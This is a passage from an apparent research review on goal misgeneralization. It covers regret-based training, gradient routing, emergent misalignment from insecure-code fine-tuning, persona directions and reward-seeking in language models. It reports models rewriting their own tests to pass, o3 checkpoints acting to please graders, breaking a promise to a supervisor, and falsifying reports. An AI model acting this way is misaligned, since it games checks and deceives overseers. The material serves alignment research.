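The training failed at size 1 even though the reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The reward model could have penalized an agent for ignoring the cheese, but this agent went back to training in mazes where going to the corner always reached the cheese, so it was never penalized. A reward that improves on the old one helps only if the agent also trains in levels where the two rewards differ. ACE met this condition by training the agent on levels where the coin had been moved.

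GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent, but it solved only 10 per cent of mazes itself. A judge can therefore be useful without being able to do the task. The results come from comparing one agent with another at each region size, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

### Expected value and regret

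Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the true reward and change which levels the agent trains on. In a level θ, the expected value of a policy π is the average total reward it collects there, discounted for delay:

V(π, θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Standard training maximizes the average of V over a fixed mixture of levels. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best possible policy for that level:

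G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the mixture of levels that makes it largest:

minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ),

where Λ is a mixture of levels and G(π, Λ) is the average regret over it.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes and elsewhere in 1 per cent. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it, however long it takes. One policy always goes to the corner. Another heads for the cheese wherever it is, but fails to reach it 2 per cent of the time. The adversary can also choose mazes where walls completely enclose the cheese.

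| Maze | Best possible value | Corner-seeker | Imperfect cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corner-seeker averages 0.99 on the training mixture and the cheese-seeker averages 0.98, so standard training favors the corner-seeker. Learning to respond to misplaced cheese could raise the corner-seeker's average by at most 0.01.

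The corner-seeker's greatest regret is 1, compared with 0.02 for the cheese-seeker, so minimax regret selects the cheese-seeker. When the agent is a corner-seeker, the adversary presents only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, which raises the possible gain from responding to the cheese from 0.01 to 1. Once the agent has learned to respond to the cheese, its regret in these mazes falls and the adversary moves on to other mazes.

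The bottom row shows why the adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing the agent's value. An adversary that minimized value would choose levels with walled-in cheese, where every policy gets 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in the maze with cheese in the corner. For most training mixtures, about 80 per cent of the adversary's levels were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

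### What the theorem guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimax regret, its value is within ε of the optimum on every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimax regret is zero. Regret is the value a policy loses relative to the optimum, so this policy loses at most ε on the worst mixture and no more than that on any other.

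The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. But the theorem makes several other assumptions:

- The adversary can choose levels where the goals differ. In standard CoinRun, it would find none.
- The reward is correct in those levels, even if they are strange ones that the designer never thought about.
- The adversary finds the mixture with the highest regret. If it only comes close, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
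- The agent sees the whole level. If two levels look the same but call for different actions, no policy can avoid regret in both, and the guarantee can become looser.

The theorem also concerns policies that training has already brought close to the minimax optimum. It doesn't say that any existing algorithm gets there.

### How the methods did in the gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations in their three small games: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels where the agent's regret seems highest. It alternates between sampling new levels for the store and training the agent on stored ones. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's start, and keeps the new versions with high regret. In the main experiments,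 the edits could create more levels where the goals differed, but only from levels where they already did.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires the highest possible return in each level. A practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level so far. The researchers compared it with an "oracle" that calculates the true maximum by solving the level, which is feasible only because the games are small.

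In the maze with cheese in the corner, standard training needed 10 per cent of levels to have the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent, and some with less. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

The other combinations fell short of the theory. Each stopped working when the share of useful levels was too low, because an adversary that has never sampled a useful level can't replay or copy it. In tests with the cheese in 122 positions, an agent still missed it in some of them.

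Keys and Chests caused the most trouble, and ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse there than standard training. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent opens one chest, the most it has ever opened in that level. Ignoring delay, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0 because the agent has matched its own best result. The adversary then passes over the level the agent most needs. Chests are scarce in these levels, so the agent seldom beats that result by chance.

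Even when the training mixture contained no levels where the goals differed, ACCEL could prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels by moving the cheese at random. In that case, the information came from the person who designed the edits and chose to vary the cheese's position.

Regret-based training took about 80 minutes per agent in the two cheese games, and standard training took 40, because the adversary has to try out extra levels. In the dish game, longer standard training gradually overcame the failure when 0.1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. At lower shares, standard training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

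### Confining a goal to part of the network

Another approach lets the network learn an unwanted goal but keeps that goal in a part the designer can switch off. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried this on a 5-by-5 grid with two target squares, a diamond and a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond, but only some episodes have oversight, meaning that the training program can identify the square the agent reached. The agent can see which squares are under oversight.

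The obvious reward gives −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other target. Agents trained this way learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. Cloud and colleagues instead used a network with two modules, one for each target, and a gate that mixes their outputs. When the agent reaches a diamond under oversight, training updates only the diamond module and trains the gate to use it. When the agent reaches a ghost under oversight, training does the same with the ghost module. In all other episodes, training updates the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers use the diamond module alone.

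With oversight of 5 per cent of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much. It beat the other methods even at 1 per cent. The researchers think this is because, once a few labelled episodes have given the ghost module its role, the gate also uses that module in unlabelled episodes where the agent heads for a ghost, so most of what the network learns from those episodes goes into the same module.

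Routing can't separate the coin from the wall in standard CoinRun, because every successful episode reaches both and would get the same label. The diamond and the ghost were already separate during training, and the difficulty was that few episodes had labels. The method also requires each module to work sensibly on its own, and Cloud and colleagues note that this is not true in general.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models with up to 8 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning. They add two small sets of neurons to a pretrained model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the runs in which the model cheats. Flagged runs update only the neurons marked for deletion, while all other runs update both sets. The researchers also train the model with the marked neurons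 switched off, usually on a separate task that doesn't allow cheating, so that it still works after the deletion.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and returned a test for its own answer. It earned the reward if the answer passed that test, so it could cheat by changing the test. The reward here was wrong, whereas CoinRun's was only ambiguous. The monitor could detect only tests that always pass.

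When the researchers penalized flagged runs, the model stopped using such tests but learned to remove one of the puzzle's rules from the test, which it did in about 26 per cent of runs. With routing, the model cheated in the detectable way in up to 38 per cent of runs before the deletion, and almost never cheated in any way afterwards. Its solve rate on a version where cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

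The monitor never affected the reward in this experiment, so the model gained nothing by evading it. But routing often left models worse at the intended task than penalties did, partly because useful skills can end up in the deleted neurons. It can also fail to remove cheating if what the model learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. Ward and colleagues used simple monitors with known blind spots and chose tasks where penalties were bound to backfire, so the comparison doesn't show how often routing would be the better choice.

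### What each method needs

Most of these methods need situations where the goals differ, and something that identifies the right goal in them.

| Method | Situations where the goals differ | What identifies the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions in some training levels | Enough to affect average reward | The true reward |
| Minimax regret | Very few, or edits that create them | The true reward |
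| ACE | Levels without reward | One answer from a person |
| Language model feedback | Levels without reward, and some variety in the original training | The language model's preferences |
| Gradient routing | Episodes that reach one goal but not the other | Labels for a small share of episodes |

If a designer can generate levels that separate the intended goal from other goals, and trusts the reward in them, a human judge adds little. The easiest remedy is to mix in more of those levels, as in the CoinRun experiment with random coins. Selecting levels by regret helps when the useful ones are rare or hard to recognize. A person or another judge becomes useful when the levels exist but nobody can compute the reward in them. If the goals separate only after training, the agent can still ask an expert for help, as Trinh and colleagues tried, but an expert must be available and the agent's own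 goal doesn't change.

A better built-in preference is the only option that doesn't require training levels that separate the two goals. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent six copies of the grid marking the dish's position and only one of the grid marking the cheese's, to make the failure clearer. When they used one copy of each, even standard training became fairly robust with very few levels that separated the two goals. The way the input presents a feature can therefore change which goal the agent learns, even when the reward stays the same.

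Earlier training can also create a preference, as Brown and Young found when their maze agents kept pursuing features of their first goal. Giulio Starace investigated another possibility, giving the agent its task in words, in a 2023 master's thesis. But a preference helps only if it favours the intended goal. A network that favours objects over positions would help if the designer wants the agent to go to the cheese, but not if the designer wants it to go to the corner, and the designer can't tell from the original training levels which goal the agent has learned.

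## Language models fine-tuned on data with two matching cues

The maze and CoinRun agents learned to see, move and pursue a goal in a single training run. But a language model does most of its learning before fine-tuning. Pretraining leaves it with representations of concepts such as honesty, profit and villainy, so fine-tuning can connect an existing concept to the model's answers without having to build one.

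Text can also contain cues that have no location on a screen. The example answers in a dataset can all favour the cheapest option, or all sound as if someone with bad intentions wrote them. To separate such cues, a researcher has to write new prompts in which they conflict, because there is no object to move.

Brown and Young note that developers typically follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback and from checkable rewards. They add that developers intend some of these stages to shape the model's values. The model learns to imitate given answers during supervised fine-tuning, then writes its own answers during reinforcement learning and learns from their scores.

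Supervised training and reward training may treat existing concepts differently. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared them on the same base model and data. Supervised training quickly added many highly specialized internal features, while reward training made smaller changes and largely kept the base model's features.

### Concepts that are easy to read

A model may encode the intended feature and still classify by a different one. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on different amounts of text, to sort sentences into two classes. In the training data for the ambiguous tasks, a grammatical feature and a surface feature, such as which words a sentence contains, gave the same answer. Control tasks showed that most of the models encoded both features, but most relied on the surface feature when the two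 conflicted. Models with more pretraining relied more on grammar, and they needed fewer training examples in which the features gave different answers to learn to use the grammatical one. The training was supervised, and the models' preferences were inferred only from their answers.

Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity without fine-tuning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the program asked for the values of the two unknowns before answering. The examples fit both a rule of asking for missing values and a rule of always asking something before answering. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a redundant question, such as "What's 6?"

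Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, used PPO to reward GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if an intended cue was present and negatively if it was absent. In one task, the intended cue was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the word "review" appeared whenever the rating was that high. Before fine-tuning, they trained classifiers to detect each cue and measured how many bits it took to describe the result, with fewer bits indicating an easier cue.

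When the two cues always agreed in training, the model earned more reward on tests that separated them if the intended cue was the easier one. When the intended cue was harder, the model needed more counterexamples, meaning training prompts that contained the wrong cue without the intended one. The model stopped being misled by the wrong cue when counterexamples made up 1, 5 or 50 per cent of training prompts, depending on the task.

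This takes Hermann and Lampinen's idea that a network builds on whatever is easiest to read at the start and extends it to reward training. Cruz and colleagues measured how readable each cue was, but inferred from behaviour which one the trained model used. They also left out runs that failed to learn the task, and they used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

### Always option A

An experiment with school mathematics resembles CoinRun more closely. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 word problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. A model earned the same reward whether it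 solved the problem or just chose A. They then tested the models on 135 questions with shuffled options.

Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the problems right, compared with 82 per cent after training on shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although their reward was just as ambiguous.

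The models could write out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could check whether the skill had survived. The table shows how often the reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | After 200 further steps on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
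| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave a middle figure of 19 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. The size of the effect depends on the measure, but by both measures the model solved the problem and then chose A in many cases.

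The order of training probably helped the models learn the shortcut of choosing A. In the first stage, they gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before the reasoning. A small model can rarely solve a word problem without working it out, so choosing A was by far the easiest way to earn reward. By the time the models reasoned before answering, they were already in the habit of choosing A, which still earned full reward.

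The habit of choosing A also spread to other questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77 per cent of 50 general-knowledge questions, up from 27 per cent. On one prompt with a harmful and an honest option, the model chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was listed as A and never when it was listed as B, which shows that the model was following position rather than content. All of this evidence is behavioural, and "choose A" is closer to a habit of pressing right than to a goal.

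### Profit or the charter

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used two cues that are more like motives. A model acts as a dispatcher that assigns one of five ships to a trade route, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a fictional charter of seven rules. The researchers first trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow one of these motives, a stage called midtraining. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested them on cases where the motives led to different choices.

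After midtraining on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words), GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if the documents had described charter-followers, and chose profit 92 per cent of the time if they had described profit-seekers. The same fine-tuning data therefore led to different motives, depending on the midtraining. Brown and Young's maze agents also carried preferences from one stage to the next, but had acquired them through reward.

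The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The profit-trained model reversed less strongly, with its profit choices falling to 46 per cent.

Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels had a large effect in CoinRun, too. After the change, the profit motive fits every fine-tuning example and the charter fits only 98 per cent of them, so the data are no longer ambiguous. Supervised training also responds strongly to rare exceptions. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answer. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. If the model has otherwise learned the task, a few conflicting examples can make up most of the remaining loss.

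The result still matters to developers because their data will contain mistakes. It also shows that asking a model about its motives has limits, since the charter-trained model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, even though it now mostly chose profit.

Models that had learned a rule still did not apply it reliably. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

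Most of these experiments used supervised training. When Baines and colleagues used GRPO on Gemma 4 without letting the model reason first, midtraining raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning. After this GRPO training, the models leaned towards profit with or without midtraining. Models allowed to reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose profit. The charter's content was evidently still in the network, but Baines and colleagues did not look for the activations that carried it.

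### Several ways to earn full reward

Reward training may favour one of two equally rewarded motives because the likelier one can pull further ahead, as in Geodesic's simple equations. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has a weight wᵢ, the probability that the model acts on it, and an average reward rᵢ. The weights come from adjustable numbers ηᵢ through

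wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / (e^(η₁) + e^(η₂) + …).

Training by gradient ascent changes each number at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R),

where R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear. Two policies that both earn the maximum have the same rᵢ − R, so the one with the larger weight grows faster.

Suppose the model follows the profit motive 30 per cent of the time, follows the charter 20 per cent of the time and answers wrongly otherwise. Following either one earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1 per cent, the model follows profit about 82 per cent of the time and the charter 17 per cent. The ratio of profit to charter has grown from 1.5 to 4.8, although both always earned the same reward. If every policy had earned full reward from the start, the weights would not have changed.

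This could explain the shift towards profit under GRPO if profit was already the more likely motive when reward training began. But in a real network, training can also change the policies themselves, which the mathematics holds fixed.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that behaves much like such a mixture. They used supervised training to teach Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, which showed which policy was active. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A only. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero, even though the two sets contained the same questions. The experiment shows that reward can select between two policies, but because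 the researchers had trained both into the model, it does not show that ordinary pretraining produces such clearly separate policies.

### From insecure code to general malice

In the most-discussed case of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that had security flaws, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

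The training answers fit both a narrow description, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user", though the narrow one would have been enough for the task. Unlike in CoinRun, the training examples themselves were harmful, so the model did not learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

How often the broad trait appears depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the well-known 20 per cent rate comes from eight questions the original team selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

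In the original study, control models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. On the original tests, control models fine-tuned to give insecure code to users who asked for it for educational purposes did not either. The second control suggests that the misalignment came from the apparent intention behind the code rather than from its flaws.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest models, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code on both seeds. Three other models showed a significant increase on one seed.

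They also tested the models at intervals during training. On average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping there would avoid the broad misalignment while sacrificing little of the coding task, which is good evidence that the task does not require the misalignment.

Reward training can produce the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with one grader that rewarded bad answers and another that rewarded good ones, on code and on health, legal and car-repair advice. Rewarding bad answers caused broad misalignment in many of these areas. Because a reward is a single number with far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suggest that training used a representation of the broad trait that the model already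 had.

Reward also had a stronger effect on models without safety training, a difference that did not appear with supervised fine-tuning. This fits the mixture account, because reward training can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives.

### Looking for the persona

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations into a sum of a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. They ranked the directions by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad answers, then added the top 1,000 to the model's activations one at a time, as with steering vectors. Ten strongly controlled misalignment.

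The most effective direction responded to the speech of morally dubious characters in pretraining text, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" direction. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones that the researchers compared.

Here the researchers identified an internal feature and tested its effect, unlike in the experiments with option A and the charter. This feature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other directions involved sarcasm and no single direction reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also describes an "assistant persona" direction that weakens in misaligned models. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below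 1 per cent.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models, and steering with one direction at a time produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these directions, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Both results suggest that broad misalignment depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

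### Keeping an unwanted concept out of fine-tuning

If researchers can find the unwanted direction, they can try to stop training from using it. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a supervised method for this, CAFT, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). A person first identifies directions that represent the unwanted concept, using a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. CAFT then projects each direction out of the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without the concept. Hilton and colleagues used the same projection to make a CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws, but they applied it after training.

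Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that this removes too much, since the model may need the concept for the task. Their method, GRASP, also uses supervised training but leaves the activations alone and restricts the changes to the weights. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix, uvᵀ, where v is a direction in the layer's input and u one in its output. It then discards that model and trains again from the start, replacing each gradient g with

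g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ is the size of the gradient's component along uvᵀ. The model can still use whatever pretraining stored there but can't learn to rely on it more.

They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and compared it with published results for CAFT. The task score is the share of the model's code for new requests that is vulnerable, so a higher score means the model learned more of the training task. The score was 39.9 per cent before fine-tuning.

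| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Misaligned answers, among coherent ones | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Nobody has to label the unwanted concept for GRASP, but the method needs some other way to tell it from the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in one consistent direction, while the task spreads its influence over many. With enough data, they prove that the match between the component found and the true one falls short of perfect by at most about

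2m / (s√r).

Here s is the average strength of the trait's push, m is the strength of the task's push, and r is the number of directions the task spreads over. If s is five times m and r is 25, the shortfall is at most 0.08.

A malicious persona behind thousands of varied programming tasks may fit this description. The coin and the wall would not, because neither is obviously the simple trait or the varied task. If the intended concept caused the largest change, GRASP would suppress it. The researchers recommend inspecting the component before removing it, so the method still depends on a person's judgement about what the model should learn.

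Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appears late, which also seems at odds with the assumption that the trait's push is much stronger than the task's. The two may be compatible if the model changes internally well before its behaviour does. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona direction became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

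Another approach is to change the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered test accuracy, but most of that loss disappeared when the training prompts, but not the test prompts, told the model to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance. The instruction already accounts for the pattern, so there is less pressure during training for it to become part of the model's usual behaviour.

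The same method reduced flattery in Gemma 2B. In its training data, the user always proposed a correct solution to a mathematics problem, so agreeing with the user always meant agreeing with a correct solution. Prompts during training that told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to endorse wrong solutions later. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit, so the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Both experiments used supervised training and measured only behaviour.

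### Misalignment that needs a reminder

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the broad trait or only restrict when it appears. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they changed the setting of the "I feel bored" prompt from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

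These data fit a third description, "do harm when fish are involved". It explains them better than general malice does, because an always malicious model would be unlikely to produce the harmless recipes. The model's harmful behavior still extended beyond recipes, but it appeared under narrower conditions.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the fine-tuning data, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent. The rate was 25.0 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate on these Python-string prompts was 22.3 per cent.

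Wang and colleagues almost completely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. But they tested it with ordinary questions, so they may have missed some remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations and could still bring out the misalignment with cues from coding.

The educational control also now looks weaker. After fine-tuning on the educational version of the data, GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment when test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. Stating that purpose in the training data had not fully prevented the model from learning to be misaligned, and mentioning it in a prompt could bring the misalignment out.

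Inoculation prompts had the same drawback. The inoculating sentence could trigger misalignment at test time, and so could harmless sentences of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but persisted when the model trained on answers it had written itself. That condition is closer to reward training, where Anthropic has used inoculation on its production models.

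## Language models that learn to please the grader

A maze agent sees walls, a mouse and some cheese, but not the program that calculates its reward. A language model is pretrained on text about reinforcement learning, and it can infer from a programming task that hidden tests will probably score its answer. Its goal can therefore attach to the score itself. The goals "do the task" and "satisfy the grader" (the automated process that scores answers) lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. They lead to different behavior when the grader has a flaw or when there is no grader.

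*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares reward-seeking in language models with the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. It calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition includes a model that seeks approval only as a means, for example to avoid modification, but not one that earns high reward without representing the grader.

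Some models write about their graders. In one example, which the researchers picked by hand, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a version saved during training) was asked for a random odd number. It noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so counting only written reasoning would miss some cases.

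### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A better test changes what the model believes the grader rewards and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the new preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may not believe it or may think it is being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts from a fictional world in which some claim is true, and the model under study learns to predict their text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what graders reward and what other parties prefer. They leave out how AI models respond, so the model under study can't just copy a described behaviour. Each claim had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

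The first claims were about Python style, where neither option is more correct than the other. A programmer can build a list in one line (a "comprehension") or with a loop, use single or double quotation marks, and catch errors or let the program stop. The grader was contrasted with users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.

Teaching a model one claim at a time did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership switched to comprehensions after reading that EU law favoured them, because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law. The researchers therefore trained each copy on two opposed claims and a second copy on the reverse. If R is how often a copy's code shows a feature f, the gap between the grader and users is

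R(grader rewards f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader rewards the opposite, users prefer f).

A model that ignores both claims scores 0, one that always follows the grader scores 1, and one that always follows users scores −1. To average across features, the researchers replaced each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move further in that direction.

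Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please one known party. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please in every comparison. But on the three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this partly to the original model, which already leaned towards the grader, and note that training had still moved the gap towards users. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party the model favours overall.

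### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short problems and on a test about promises, but results were mixed on two others.

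In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete the task. For this test, the researchers wrote new documents about honesty and task completion. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and each percentage is based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
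|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would only run the tests. It then made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

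Training that rewards cheating also widened the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two models to exploit flawed coding tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that this matches Redwood's impression of how strongly each model had learned to cheat. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which appears to describe the same two models, reports that their cheating carried over only partially to new situations, where they sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts. A large gap on Python style therefore doesn't mean that a model will exploit every grader.

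### Do the documents reveal a goal or create one?

A model may pay attention to graders because it has just trained on 20 million tokens about them and their rivals. Højmark and colleagues made this more likely by leaving out two standard precautions that keep new facts from coming up in unrelated tasks. With those precautions in place, the models could state the facts when asked but often didn't use them.

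The comparison between checkpoints answers much of this objection. Both checkpoints trained on the same documents, so the documents alone can't explain why one gap is 16 percentage points and the other 78. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law didn't grow too, as they should have if the later checkpoint were simply better at absorbing documents. The researchers also found that longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to recall the documents, didn't adequately explain the rise.

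Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little. Documents in which the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much more. A habit of finishing tasks can't by itself explain why the model became honest when the documents attributed the demand for honesty to the grader but stayed dishonest when they attributed it to the leadership.

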